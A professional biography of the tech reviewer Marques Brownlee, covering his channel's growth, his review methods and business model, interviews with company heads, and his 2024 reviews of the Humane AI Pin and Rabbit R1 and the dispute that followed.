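# Marques Brownlee (MKBHD): a professional biography

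## A teenager's laptop videos become a full-time job, 2009 to 2015

Marques Keith Brownlee is an American video maker who reviews phones, computers, cars and other consumer technology on YouTube. He works under the name MKBHD, his initials plus the abbreviation for high definition, and viewers often call his main channel by the same name. He posted his first technology video in January 2009, as a 15-year-old high-school student in New Jersey. By October 2026 the main channel had 20.9 million subscribers and about 5.4 billion views.

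| Date | Subscribers to the main channel |
|---|---|
| After the first 100 videos | 78 |
| August 2013 | about 460,000 |
| February 2014 | 1 million |
| August 2014 | 1.5 million |
| February 2015 | 2.2 million |
| 18 December 2019 | 10 million |
| October 2026 | 20.9 million |

Brownlee's first hundred videos had attracted fewer than a hundred people. Business Insider's *Meet 'The Best Technology Reviewer On The Planet'*, an interview from August 2014, gives the figure as 78, while Fandom, a site of fan-written wikis, gives 74.

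### The remote control

In a 2024 Stratechery interview, *An Interview with Marques Brownlee (MKBHD) About Being a YouTube Star*, Brownlee described how he made his first technology video. He needed a laptop for school and was paying with his allowance, so he set out to watch every video about every model he could choose from. He chose an HP Pavilion. When it arrived, he found a small media remote control stored in one of its slots and was baffled that he hadn't heard of it in any of the reviews. He immediately recorded a video on the laptop's webcam for the next person who bought one. He guesses that nine or ten people watched it.

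The Ringer's *The Kid Who Revolutionized YouTube's Tech Reviews* (2016) gives a slightly different account, in which Brownlee looked for videos about his new laptop, found none and made his own. Brownlee's version is probably more accurate, because it is first-hand and fits what he had told his university's magazine years earlier. In Stevens Institute of Technology's *Tech Influencer And Stevens Alum Marques Brownlee '15 Talks Latest Tech Trends* (2017), he said that other people's videos had led him to buy that laptop.

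The video runs for nearly three minutes. When Brownlee watched it again at 22 with a reporter from The Ringer, he complained that he sounded like Elmo, shouted at his younger self to tilt the laptop away from a reflection, and put his head in his hands when the boy could not say what one of the buttons did. He cheered up when his younger self remarked on how small the remote looked in his large hand, a remark he was still making in 2016.

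Sources give different dates for the start of the channel, depending on what they count as the beginning. Brownlee opened the YouTube account on 21 March 2008. KHSU's *YouTuber Marques Brownlee Talks Ten Years Tech* dates the remote-control video to 1 January 2009, and most accounts of his career start there. But The Open's *Marques Brownlee*, a short profile from the golf championship, mentions an earlier upload titled "13-Year-Old Golf Swing Analysis". Brownlee was already 14 when he opened the account, so the swing may have been filmed before then.

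### Screen recordings and free software

Brownlee made more videos about the laptop, covering the software that came with it and the mouse and cooling stand he bought for it. But most of his early videos were screencasts, which are recordings of a computer screen with a voice explaining what is on it. He would record for two or three minutes and upload the file unedited, so he could finish several in a day. The screencasts were usually about free software, which suited a teenager whose allowance, according to a quotation from him in Face2Face Africa, was $5 a week.

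At first, Brownlee told nobody about the videos, not even his family. He told Business Insider that the first few had no views or comments. Then, when someone left a comment asking about something else, he made his next video about it. He also traded ideas over Skype with other high-school students who made tutorials. He was already preoccupied with the polish that reviewers later praised. In a 2019 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, he recalled chasing the highest possible frame rate and the smoothest blur on a moving mouse cursor, and called it "so stupid".

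After Apple released its Safari web browser for Windows, Brownlee posted one of these tutorials, a guide to installing it, and went to bed. By morning the video had a couple of hundred views, which startled him because he had only about a hundred subscribers. Some viewers must have come from elsewhere, presumably by searching for help with the new browser. He concluded that people wanted timely, practical information and that he could provide it: "if you are early to be helpful, you are probably helping the most people."

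Brownlee stopped making videos for several months in his last year of high school, when he had college applications to write and sports practice three days a week. He stopped completely because he did not trust himself to make only a few. Once at college, he went back to making five a week.

Interviewers often ask Brownlee which video made the channel successful, and he declines to pick one. He asked The Ringer's reporter to imagine a sheet of paper that shades from blue to yellow, and then to find the first yellow point. He described the channel's growth to Y Combinator as a slope running from no videos to a thousand. He also said growth might speed up on its own because people are more willing to take buying advice from a reviewer with a million subscribers than from one with a hundred.

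### Praise, a knife and a sheet of supposed sapphire

People outside that audience began to notice Brownlee in 2013. On 3 August Vic Gundotra, a senior executive at Google, wrote on the company's social network that Brownlee was "the best technology reviewer on the planet right now". Google owns YouTube, which carried Brownlee's videos and sold the advertising on them. Business Insider based a headline on the phrase a year later, and Smith (2018) still used it in the title *Marques Brownlee, 'the best technology reviewer on the planet'*.

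That November, Brownlee filmed himself scratching the LG G Flex, a curved phone whose back was supposed to heal its own scratches, with a knife. Technology sites shared the video. According to the fan site Fandom, it got more than a million views in its first day, though that figure may be too high.

On 7 July 2014, Brownlee published a video that reached the general press. Apple had not yet announced the iPhone 6, but its screen was rumored to have a cover of sapphire, a hard transparent crystal that Apple already used over the home button and rear camera of the iPhone 5s. Sonny Dickson, who had a record of obtaining unreleased Apple parts, gave Brownlee what appeared to be the new phone's front panel. *Apple's iPhone 6 Will Probably Have an Unscratchable Screen* (Newman, 2014), published in *Time*, describes how Brownlee stabbed the panel with a knife, scraped it with keys and bent it under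 his sneaker, apparently without damaging it. He did not test it against impact, which matters because sapphire resists scratches well but is brittle.

Brownlee told *The Guardian* he was certain that the alleged iPhone 6 front panel was Apple's. MacRumors' *Expert Believes Alleged iPhone 6 Sapphire Front Panel Could Be 'Legitimate'* (2014) reported that Neil Alford, a materials scientist at Imperial College London, thought the panel could well be sapphire.

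Less than two weeks later, Brownlee released a second video showing that the knife test had proved very little. He based it on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which. According to Business Insider's *Here's What Happens When The iPhone 6 Meets Sandpaper*, his knife rated 5.5, the ordinary toughened glass on the iPhone 5s rated 6.8, and pure sapphire rates 9. The knife should therefore have failed to scratch the iPhone 5s as well. To distinguish glass from sapphire, he chose two sandpapers of intermediate hardness, one of garnet (about 7) and one of emery (about 8).

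Both scratched the panel, but they damaged the iPhone 5s glass more and left no visible mark on that phone's sapphire home button, according to MacRumors' *4.7-Inch iPhone 6 Front Panel Subjected to More Rigorous Scratch Tests* (2014). Brownlee concluded that the panel was not pure sapphire, which he said would cost too much and flex too little for a whole screen. He thought it was a composite containing sapphire, and pointed to an Apple patent for such a material. The video ended with Brownlee and some friends, including the comedian Joe Rogan, destroying the panel with a bow and arrow.

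The sandpaper test is good evidence against pure sapphire but weak evidence for a composite, since garnet should not scratch an outer layer of sapphire. MacRumors said a sapphire coating was possible but also suggested a simpler explanation, a newer generation of toughened glass.

Apple announced the phone on 9 September. The smaller model had a 4.7-inch screen, the size of Brownlee's panel, and a glass cover. Apple (2014) called the glass "shaped" in its press release and "ion-strengthened" at the launch. PhoneArena's *New iPhone 6 and 6 Plus don't have sapphire displays* explains that ion-strengthening replaces sodium ions in the surface of the glass with larger potassium ions, which makes it stronger. The finished phone's glass cover supported the second video's finding that the panel was not pure sapphire, but contradicted the first video's premise and the composite theory.

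The rumor had some basis. In the fall of 2013, Apple agreed to advance $578 million to a manufacturer, GT Advanced Technologies, for sapphire meant for iPhones. By late April 2014, GT had failed to meet the required standards, according to findings that the US securities regulator, the SEC (2019), published when it charged the company with misleading investors. GT settled without admitting or denying the findings. VentureBeat's *New source confirms Apple originally planned sapphire screened iPhone 6* also cites a report, based on an analyst's checks with suppliers, that sapphire screens cracked in drop tests. Brownlee did not include a drop test, which would have mattered most if that report is right.

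The first video, a stunt, had passed eight million views by August 2016. An explainer correcting it had about 2.7 million views roughly seven months after it was posted, according to Brownlee's channel page. The counts were taken at different times, so the comparison is rough, but the correction seems to have reached far fewer people.

The sapphire video doesn't seem to have made the channel, whose subscriber growth looks much more gradual than a breakthrough would produce. The channel gained roughly 85,000 subscribers a month between August 2013 and February 2014. It gained about 90,000 a month from then until early August, a period that includes the video and the press coverage, and about 115,000 a month over the following half-year. These figures are estimates from rounded totals.

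### Where the devices and the money come from

Reviewers who buy every product soon run out of money and publish late, so they usually rely on review units, which manufacturers supply to critics, often before the product goes on sale. Brownlee received his first, a small Bluetooth keyboard, within a year or two of starting, and reviewed it. He also received a mouse and discounted software licenses, but phones took much longer. Austin Evans, a friend with his own technology channel, told The Ringer that in 2011 and 2012 most companies would not even answer an email. Apple held out longest. In 2015 it invited Brownlee to the launch of a new MacBook, the first time it had invited a YouTuber to one of its press events.

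Early access normally comes with an embargo, a date and time before which the reviewer agrees not to publish. When it lifts, Brownlee says, 15 or 20 videos about the same phone can appear at once, and a typical viewer will watch one or two. Being early, the lesson of the Safari tutorial, no longer sets a reviewer apart, because everyone with a review unit is equally early. Reviewers have to give people another reason to click. Brownlee has responded by filming more elaborately and including some insight or information that the other videos lack.

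The company gets a burst of attention on a day it chooses, and it hopes for favorable coverage. In Stevens Institute of Technology's *YouTube Superstar Influencer Marques Brownlee '15 Talks Tech, Campus Memories*, Brownlee says that constant pressure from public-relations staff to make products look good is one of the hardest parts of the work.

The money comes mostly from two forms of advertising. In the first, YouTube sells ads around the videos and, by Brownlee's account, gives the creator 55% of the income and keeps the rest. Advertisers pay by the thousand views, and Brownlee estimates that a video about credit cards may earn seven or eight times as much as a makeup video with the same number of views, because a new credit-card customer is worth so much to a bank.

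The other form is the sponsored segment, in which a company pays the creator directly to include an advertisement in a video. Sponsored segments earn the most per view, and Brownlee explains why with the example of Samsung selling a phone. Samsung can advertise to everyone on YouTube, most of whom are not shopping for a phone. It can pay more to appear only on technology videos. Or it can pay Brownlee directly to reach his viewers, who already know its products and may be about to buy one. To use invented numbers, suppose each sale is worth $100 to the company. If one in 10,000 general viewers buys the phone, a thousand views are worth $10, compared with $100 if one in 1,000 of a phone reviewer's viewers buys it.

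Sponsored segments take more work, too. Someone has to negotiate the fee and the contract, and the sponsor may ask for several rounds of changes. Brownlee was used to finishing a video in 48 hours, and he remembers sending early sponsored segments for review and waiting most of a day for each reply. The arrangement is also awkward because a company like Samsung can sponsor one video and be the subject of the next. Brownlee says that advertising rates do not influence what he covers.

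How much Brownlee earned as a student is unclear. He told the Stevens magazine that he had made videos for more than six years "with zero financial incentive", but in 2014 he told Business Insider that YouTube advertising more than covered his production costs. His remark to the magazine may have meant that money was not his motive. A year after he graduated, The Ringer quoted an estimate by the tracking site Social Blade that he earned up to $502,100 a year from advertising.

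### Stevens, and after

Brownlee finished high school in 2011 and went to Stevens Institute of Technology in Hoboken, New Jersey, which he chose because it combined a technical emphasis with a strong business school. He studied business and technology, with concentrations in marketing and information systems. By his third year he was running a channel with a million subscribers alongside his courses. Stevens's *What Drives MKBHD?* describes this as his biggest challenge as a student.

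In his first year, Brownlee turned down a job as an on-camera presenter for TechnoBuffalo, a technology site in Los Angeles. Around 2014 he turned down CNN and another television news outlet, both of which wanted someone to talk about technology on air. He told The Ringer that he would not enjoy being on television if it meant he no longer handled the whole process of making videos, from setting up the shots to adjusting the color.

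But he had no fixed plan to live off the channel. In the summer of 2014 he told Business Insider that he would finish his degree, since he had come so far with it, and "wing it from there". In February 2015, UrbanGeekz's *Marques Brownlee* (2015) put the channel at over 2.2 million subscribers, up from Smith's count of 1.5 million. He graduated that May and made the channel his job.

Making videos became Brownlee's full-time job, though he also played ultimate frisbee professionally for little more than travel money. In 2016 he said he divided his time about equally between the two. After graduation he was still working in a 12-by-12-foot bedroom in a Hoboken apartment, and he had not yet hired anyone.

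## A studio team, a podcast and interviews with company heads, 2016 to 2024

Brownlee moved out of the Hoboken apartment in 2016, and his company now works from a studio in Kearny, New Jersey. He worked alone for about seven years before hiring his first employee, Andrew Manganelli. He decided he needed help after covering CES, a consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, where he had wanted someone to hold the camera and carry spare batteries. In a June 2024 interview with Stratechery, he could not remember which year's show it was, but he guessed that he had hired Manganelli about eight years earlier. He had a team of 15 at the time of the interview.

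Brownlee compares a new video maker to an octopus whose arms each do a different job, such as filming, lighting, sound, editing or answering email. To grow, the creator cuts off an arm and hands it to someone who can do that job all day. The octopus's three hearts are the work Brownlee keeps. He named only two to Stratechery: reviewing products, and deciding what the next video will be and how to approach it. In a 2025 interview with Think with Google, Google's marketing publication, he listed the three as appearing on camera, writing and reviewing.

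The jobs Brownlee handed over include research, script supervision and motion graphics. One employee negotiates with sponsors, whose payments he estimated to Y Combinator made up about a fifth of his income in 2019. Editing was among the last jobs he handed over. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's account of a talk he gave there, he edited about the first 1,500 videos and made their thumbnails himself before hiring specialists for both. He did not stop editing entirely, and on the day of the Stratechery interview he expected to start editing a video about golf technology the next morning.

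### How the team makes a review

Brownlee's reviews usually begin with a briefing in which the manufacturer explains what is new and describes the ideal situation for using it. He then uses the product in his daily life to find out whether that situation ever arises. He calls himself a "professional user" and mainly wants to know whether people will still use a feature after the first day.

The LG G8, a phone from 2019, let its owner open an app by waving a hand over the screen. Brownlee liked the idea and tried to think of a use for it, such as looking something up on YouTube while cooking with dirty hands. But the wave only opened the app, and he still had to touch the screen to type a search. He says that using the feature changed his mind, and he classed it as a gimmick.

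Brownlee told the Stevens audience that he never keeps a phone for more than about a month. Switching so often gives him fresh comparisons, but a month is too short to learn how a battery wears or how well a company supports its software. He also has strong tastes and will always prefer the phone with the sharper screen, while many buyers cannot see the difference or just want the bigger one. He says regular viewers know his preferences and can discount them.

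Once the team has settled on a verdict, Brownlee scripts almost the entire review. He builds it around comparisons with the product's predecessor and its current rivals. He cuts most of the technical detail he has gathered, so new viewers sometimes conclude that his videos are for casual buyers, and he admits he is tempted to put the detail back to prove that he knows it. Scripts for other videos are looser because the team cannot predict what will happen during filming.

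The team films with expensive equipment, including RED cinema cameras, which Brownlee focuses by hand, and a robot that moves the camera for some shots. A video can take from a day to a week. A typical review takes about three days, though Brownlee would like longer. He describes himself as close to a perfectionist, but says a video that is 95% right and finished is better than one that is 99% right and still in progress.

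The title and the thumbnail, the small picture people see before they click, come next. Brownlee considers them at least half of a video's success. A dull title can keep people from watching a good video, but a misleading one also hurts it, because YouTube stops recommending a video if many people click on it and quickly leave. In 2024 YouTube let creators test three thumbnails against one another, but only with the same title. This made it risky to split a phrase between the title and the thumbnail, since the title had to work with all three.

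Packaging matters because Brownlee has two audiences. The smaller one is people searching for a product they may buy, and he writes the reviews for them. A title with the product's name and the word "review" would be enough for this group. The larger audience watches for entertainment and may never buy the products, so it needs another reason to click. Brownlee's rule is that a title must be both accurate and entertaining. In April 2024, critics of his Humane AI Pin review accused him of failing to meet that standard.

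After publishing a video, Brownlee reads the comments and gives them different weight depending on when they arrive. In the first hour, people are mostly reacting to the title. Over the rest of the day, subscribers who have watched the video leave useful remarks. He finds the comments that arrive after that the most useful, because they come from people who searched for the product and wanted an answer.

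### Waveform and the other channels

The team's podcast, Waveform, let Brownlee discuss what he left out of his scripted videos. He told YouTube executive Robert Kyncl that the main channel was "polished for clarity" and that he and Manganelli had plenty of thoughts that did not fit it, as Kyncl reports in *Marques Brownlee shares how podcasting can help creators succeed*.

The first full episode of Brownlee's podcast, Waveform, came out on 9 August 2019. Some listings give the date as 31 July, when a 48-second trailer, Waveform's *Introducing* (2019), was released. Brownlee had originally wanted to talk mainly to other creators, because he could find no articles on the problems of an established channel, such as how to start a new series. The finished show was broader, and Tubefilter's *Tech Reviewer Marques Brownlee Drops 'Waveform' Podcast Alongside Studio71* (2019) lists technology news,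 advice on running a channel and interviews with people from the industry. Studio71, a company that works with online video makers, was the launch partner.

Manganelli has been a host from the start, and David Imel joined later. According to the trailer, episodes would come out every other week, but by 2021 the show was weekly. Episodes run from about 45 minutes to more than two hours. Guests have included Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering.

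Waveform began as an audio show, and in May 2021 the team started putting full video episodes on YouTube. Brownlee told Kyncl that people searching there for a topic or a guest come across the podcast by accident. In September 2021 the publisher Vox Media took over the show's advertising sales, marketing and distribution, Tubefilter (2021) reported.

Vox Media had already worked with Brownlee on *Retro Tech*, a series for YouTube Originals, YouTube's line of commissioned programs. The series started on 2 December 2019 and received an Emmy nomination. In each episode, Brownlee looked at one famous piece of old technology with other YouTubers, celebrities, educators or inventors.

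The Studio, which opened in the summer of 2021, shows the team at work. Auto Focus began as a series of car videos on the main channel and later became its own channel, with more than a million subscribers by June 2024. Brownlee had always liked cars, but at 25 he had not driven many. Tesla's electric cars gave him a way to start reviewing cars because he could treat them as technology products. They also gave him a new subject when phones were changing less each year.

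### Interviews

Brownlee was interviewing executives while still a student. In December 2013 Dennis Woodside, then chief executive of Motorola, told him that the company had almost finished a prototype of a modular phone, whose parts the owner could swap. Earlier that year Brownlee had asked President Barack Obama a question during a live Google event. In December 2015 he interviewed the basketball player Kobe Bryant about sneaker technology on the floor of Bryant's home arena in Los Angeles.

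On 17 January 2016, NBC and YouTube held a debate between the three candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination, and Brownlee asked them about encryption in a recorded video. Technology companies were building products with end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. Law-enforcement officials wanted a "back door" that would let investigators with a warrant unscramble messages. The companies replied that hackers and foreign governments could use it too. Brownlee asked whether the two sides could find common ground, and where the candidates stood on privacy and security.

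Martin O'Malley said that the government should need a warrant whichever door it used. Bernie Sanders talked instead about how much data private companies collect. Hillary Clinton praised a recent meeting between officials and technology executives and called for better cooperation on intelligence. Edwards (2016), in *How Democrats Flubbed the Encryption Question at Debate*, concluded that none of the candidates appeared to understand the controversy. O'Malley's answer missed the central difficulty, which is that investigators with a warrant still get only scrambled text. Brownlee had framed the dispute correctly, but his broad question invited general answers, and he could not follow up because it was recorded.

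Brownlee interviewed Bill Gates for the second time in February 2020, about the work of the Gates Foundation. When the conversation moved on to climate change, Gates said passenger cars were among the more promising places to cut emissions, but that cleaner technologies would cost more at first. He praised Tesla, then mentioned that he had just bought an electric Porsche. Ruffo (2020), in *Bill Gates Tells Marques Brownlee He Got His First EV*, recommended the whole interview but regretted that Brownlee had not asked why Gates chose the Porsche over a Tesla. Brownlee did ask about the car's drawbacks, and Gates named its range and the shortage of places to charge it.

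In September 2020 Brownlee interviewed Mark Zuckerberg about augmented reality, which adds digital images to a person's view of the real world. Brownlee asked whether Google Glass, an early pair of computerized glasses, had been ahead of its time. Zuckerberg compared Glass to a smartwatch worn on the face and said he was not very excited about building something like that. He wanted glasses that could make a distant person appear in the room as a hologram, according to UploadVR's *The 5 Most Interesting Things Mark Zuckerberg Told Marques Brownlee*.

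AI was a main subject of Brownlee's interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in May 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. Pichai described practical uses, such as phone cameras that represent darker skin more accurately. He and Brownlee also discussed LaMDA, a system for free-flowing conversation that Google had just announced. Pichai said that LaMDA was still a research project, that such systems must not impersonate people, and that companies should work with governments on regulation. Android Central's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai touts the importance of AI ethics* contrasted these assurances with Google's public conflict with its own AI ethics researchers, several of whom had left, including Timnit Gebru.

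Fortune's *Marques Brownlee / MKBHD* also lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the people whose attention the channel had attracted, but does not mention an interview.

### Access and its price

Brownlee was the only YouTuber at the 2015 MacBook launch and had almost nothing to film, because Apple had designed the event for journalists. He remembers three or four YouTubers at the next one and seven or eight at the one after that. Apple now has a team that works with video makers, and its events include places and times for them to film.

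Brownlee accepts that companies offer interviews for their own benefit. He told Stratechery that Apple offers interviews with its chief executive because it wants positive messages and questions about its latest products. He says he turns down more than 99% of the requests he receives and agrees to the rest only if his audience also benefits. He also says he owns no stake in the companies he reviews and does not care how his reviews affect their share prices.

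That is a reasonable defense of the reviews, since a critic who loses early access to a phone can still buy one on the day it goes on sale. But a critic can't buy an interview with an executive like Tim Cook, who can choose a friendlier interviewer next time and decides how long the conversation lasts. Brownlee's interviews usually run 10 to 15 minutes, which he says is often all the time he gets.

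Brownlee, who owned a Tesla, interviewed Elon Musk at the company's California factory on 15 August 2018. About a week earlier, Musk had announced on Twitter that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, and the company was reportedly facing an investigation by the US securities regulator. Brownlee asked whether Tesla could make a cheaper car. Musk said a $25,000 model might be possible in about three years if the company worked very hard. He also said Tesla had made a mistake by trying to automate too much of its assembly line.

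News sites reported the price, although Engadget warned in *Elon Musk says Tesla could build $25,000 EV in about 'three years'* (2018) that it was not a promise. Three years later, Tesla was not selling such a car. Tubefilter (2018) pointed out that the interview left out Musk's troubles and that Brownlee had not asked how Tesla would increase production. The site saw this as part of a pattern, because a few months earlier Musk had dismissed financial analysts' questions as "boring" and "bonehead" on a Tesla results call, then taken questions from a YouTuber who owned Tesla shares.

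Brownlee's interview with Cook, published in June 2024, is a better test because a newspaper interviewed Cook in the same week. Apple had just announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, and an agreement to offer ChatGPT on the iPhone. Cook told Brownlee that Apple had used AI for years, for example to detect falls with its watch, and that privacy was central to its approach. Asked about ChatGPT, he said Apple had chosen the system it considered best and that users would decide each time whether to consult it, according to AppleInsider's *Tim Cook talks Apple Intelligence, OpenAI, and iconic Apple products with MKBHD*.

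The *Washington Post* got a similar answer about ChatGPT, but it also got Cook to admit that he could not be 100% sure Apple's AI wouldn't make things up. MacStories' *Interview Roundup* singled out the newspaper's interview for its straightforward questions about the ethics of AI, and recommended Brownlee's for a different moment.

That moment came when Brownlee asked Cook to rank Apple products without knowing which would come next. One was the Magic Mouse, which many people mock for its uncomfortable shape and for a charging port on its underside that makes it unusable while it charges. After a long pause, Cook praised its ergonomics. Gizmodo replied that the ergonomics were "not at all well done", and Brownlee posted the clip himself. He told Stratechery that he had heard nothing from Apple afterward and suspected that its staff did not know how unpopular the mouse was. The question embarrassed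 Cook slightly, but a harder question about Apple's new AI features would have tested Brownlee's independence more than one about an old accessory.

Some people reject the arrangement altogether. A commenter on AppleInsider's article called Brownlee practically an Apple employee and demanded that YouTubers publish their full agreements with the company, but offered no evidence that Apple had influenced the interview.

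### Awards

| Date | Award | Granted by |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Creator of the Decade | Shorty Awards, for work on social media |
| 2018 | Young Alumni Achievement Award | Stevens Institute of Technology |
| December 2020 | 30 Under 30, social media category | Forbes |
| 2021 | Creator 25 | Fortune |
| May 2024 | Honorary Doctor of Business Administration | Stevens Institute of Technology |

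Brownlee was a finalist for the Shorty Awards' podcasting prize in 2020, for Waveform. In its citation, Fortune wrote that he was more likely to examine a product honestly than to deliver "a fawning press release".

He received the doctorate nine years after graduating from Stevens, and gave the undergraduate commencement address at the same ceremony. He told the students to look for a purpose, which for some of them, as for him, might be something that did not exist yet, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Stevens Celebrates its 152nd Commencement Exercises* (2024). A few weeks later, he told Stratechery that he had not felt much pressure because he doubted that anyone remembers their commencement speech.

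## AI products enter the reviews, 2022 to 2024

The slowing improvement in phones that had led Brownlee to electric cars also led him to AI. In his June 2024 interview with Stratechery, he asked what separated an iPhone 14 from an iPhone 15. He pictures each kind of technology as an arc that climbs steeply and then flattens, and he said his goal had been to find steeper arcs, and AI was one of them. There were few AI products to review, so he covered AI partly in video essays, which he was making more often than he had five years earlier.

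AI kept Brownlee's interest because it was turning creative jobs, including some that his own team did, into "tools and buttons and apps". Cryptocurrency had also risen steeply, but he was so tired of the subject that he made no videos about it.

### Image and video generators

The team seems to have started with image generators. Video Highlight's *Can AI Replace Our Graphic Designer?* summarizes a video, probably theirs and probably from 2022, in which a host has a human designer compete with DALL-E, OpenAI's program for making pictures from written descriptions. Both had to make composite images, which combine several pictures into one.

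In February 2024 Brownlee made a video about Sora, an OpenAI model that generates video from a written description. OpenAI had not yet released the model but had published sample clips, including one of a woman walking down a Tokyo street and another of puppies playing in the snow. Brownlee pointed out the clips' flaws but thought they were much better than anything possible a year earlier.

He was less comfortable about what Sora meant for his own trade. "In the future, it gets pretty existential, man," he said, as quoted in *Time*'s *Marques Brownlee* (2024). He reasoned that a model trained on every video humans had made could not be creative in ways that humans had not already been, then added, "Right?"

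He had reason to be unsure. Human video makers also learn by watching other people's videos, so learning from old work does not rule out making something new. And a generator can take work from people without being original, because a company that needs ten seconds of puppies in the snow will not mind if similar footage already exists.

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, along with an app for making and sharing short AI videos. A writer testing it for Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* got a clip of Monroe riding a dragon. Within a week, Jimmy Donaldson, who runs the popular MrBeast channel, asked what would happen to people who make a living from video once AI videos are "just as good as normal videos". Fortune (2025) reported his post and noted that he had released an AI thumbnail generator that July and withdrawn it about a week later. Brownlee's hope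 that AI could not be original does not address Donaldson's question, which was about quality.

### The Humane AI Pin

Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, who had both worked on the iPhone at Apple, started Humane in 2018. The company had raised $230 million by the end of 2023, according to TechSpot (2024), without selling anything. Its first product, the AI Pin, is a small square computer that clips to a shirt. It has a camera, a microphone and a touchpad but no screen. The wearer asks a question aloud, and the pin speaks its answer or projects it onto the wearer's palm with a laser. It can also make calls and send messages. Humane hoped it would one day replace the smartphone.

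The pin cost $699 plus $24 a month, which comes to nearly $1,000 in the first year. Without the subscription it stopped working.

Brownlee published his review of the Humane AI Pin, "The Worst Product I've Ever Reviewed... For Now", on 14 April 2024, after about a week with the device. He thought its many faults would distract viewers from its purpose. Coconote's transcript, *Humane AI Pin*, shows that he therefore explained what Humane wanted the pin to do before describing what happened when he used it.

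The answers were often slow and sometimes wrong. The battery lasted only a few hours under heavy use. The laser projected only in green and was too dim to read outdoors. The photos looked "pretty bad" and the videos worse. Mogg's *YouTuber MKBHD says this new gadget is the worst he's ever reviewed* also lists what Brownlee liked. He could save a quick voice note while driving, and he saw the appeal of filming from the wearer's point of view, though not at that quality. He said he respected the attempt to make something new, but he told viewers to "never buy a product based on the future promise of updates to it."

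Updates might have made the pin's answers faster, but some of its problems came from its design. The New York Sun's *Humane AI Complained About the Bad Reviews. They Deserved Them* explains that the pin had its own phone number, so friends received messages from a number they did not know, and the pin could not summarize conversations on the owner's phone. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thought the decision not to use the phone people already carried was probably fatal. He called Brownlee's review brutal but fair, and "arguably generous" about what later updates might do.

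### The Rabbit R1

Later that April Brownlee reviewed the Rabbit R1, an orange plastic box about the size of a stack of Post-it notes. It cost $200 with no subscription, although owners needed a SIM card and a data plan to use it away from Wi-Fi. It had a small screen, a scroll wheel, a swiveling camera and a button to hold down while asking a question. Jesse Lyu, Rabbit's co-founder, had said he did not think Brownlee would call it the worst device he had reviewed. Brownlee did not call it that, but he considered avoiding that label a low standard to meet.

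The R1 answered faster than the AI Pin, and Brownlee liked pointing it at a long email on his computer to get a summary. His complaints were similar to those he had made about the AI Pin. According to Gadgetge's *Rabbit R1* (2024), which reproduces much of the review, the battery ran down in about four hours while the device sat idle in front of him. The R1 could not set an alarm or a timer, send an email or keep a calendar, and it confidently gave wrong answers to questions he already knew the answers to. Its menus were slow to navigate with the scroll wheel, and although it had a touchscreen, Rabbit limited touch input almost entirely to typing.

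Rabbit's main promise was a "large action model", an AI system that would operate apps for the owner, much as a person does. The company had talked of 800 apps. Four were available at launch, and all seemed broken in some way, according to Siegler (2024) in *What Are Hardware Companies Doing Here?*.

That gap explains the review's title, "Barely Reviewable". A reviewer can report only what a device does now, and most of the R1's value lay in what Rabbit said it would do later. Resell Calendar's *Did Marques Brownlee Just Kill the Rabbit R1?* quotes Brownlee as saying that technology companies were developing products "kind of backwards", and that AI gadgets were the extreme case. He said the customer got something close to useless on the first day, "but you still pay full price".

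He did see why a company might want to sell early. People bought Teslas for their range and charging network, and Tesla used the cars to collect driving data to improve Autopilot. Rabbit also needed people to use the R1 so that it could learn. But the device gave them no other reason to buy it, so Rabbit had no easy way to get the data.

Rabbit's next steps mostly support the complaint. Siegler noted that the company released an update meant to fix the battery life almost as soon as the reviews appeared, which suggests that it could have fixed the problem before launch. In November 2024, Sage Lazzaro (2024) still used the R1 in Fortune's AI newsletter as an example of a company testing its products on the public. Rabbit had just announced "teach mode", a feature for showing the device how to do a task. Brownlee had mentioned that feature in April as one of the things buyers would be gambling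 on.

Brownlee was not unusually hard on the R1. Digital Trends' *The Rabbit R1 is one of the worst gadgets I've ever reviewed* called it an "unsuccessful mess in every way imaginable".

### "We disagree on what my job is"

By then Brownlee had spent two weeks arguing over the Humane review. On 15 April Daniel Vassallo, a technology entrepreneur, wrote on X that it was "distasteful, almost unethical" to say such a thing to 18 million subscribers, because it might kill a young company. "First, do no harm," he added. Brownlee replied, "We disagree on what my job is."

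He later explained to Stratechery that his job is to tell his audience whether a product is good or bad, and that he thought Vassallo wanted him to be nicer for the company's sake.

Vassallo also argued that when one person can move a company's share price, "we usually restrict what they can say or when". But those restrictions mostly cover people with inside information or a financial interest, and Brownlee says he has neither. The argument also applies poorly to Humane, which was a private company with no public share price.

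Vassallo later narrowed his complaint, telling Business Insider that he objected to the title and not to the review, according to TechSpot. Brownlee had said in the video's first minute that he thought the pin was the worst product he had ever reviewed "in its current state", and the title's "For Now" kept some of that qualification. The title summarized his opinion accurately, but it left out everything he liked about the pin, and many people who saw it in their feeds would never have watched the video.

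Thompson defended Brownlee on different grounds. About 3.5 million people had watched the review by 16 April, and any of them might have been about to spend $700. Thompson argued that calling the verdict unethical meant valuing one company above all of those people. Abram Brown of The Information wondered why Brownlee got most of the anger when The Verge, Wired and *The Washington Post* had been just as harsh. He guessed that Humane's defenders had assumed a YouTuber was one of their own and felt betrayed when he behaved like a journalist.

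### Whether a review can kill a company

Two days after the Humane review, Brownlee (2024) answered his critics in *Do Bad Reviews Kill Companies?*, a 13-minute video. He asked whether a company with a really good product would still get all those negative reviews and then die. He said an honest review can only "accelerate whatever was already going on".

He gave the example of the first Razer Phone, whose vibration motor he had called "trash". A year later, at a briefing for the second model, a Razer representative told him to try the new motor, which was much better. A harsh review can help later customers in this way, but Razer, a company known for gaming equipment, had other products to sell while it improved the phone. A start-up with one product, like Humane, may run out of money before it can make a second version, so acceleration could seriously harm it.

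Even so, Brownlee could have spared Humane that harm only by letting his viewers discover the faults after they had paid. He said his only duty was to the people watching, so he would not "sugarcoat" a $700 device with a monthly subscription.

The evidence that the pin itself was at fault is strong. The Verge's reviewer could not think of anyone he would recommend it to. A *New York Times* reviewer's pin overheated and shut down during a photo shoot, according to GZERO Media. Brownlee's own pin had died after two hours and overheated on his chest while he wasn't using it. He suspected his unit was defective, but other reviewers he texted were having the same trouble.

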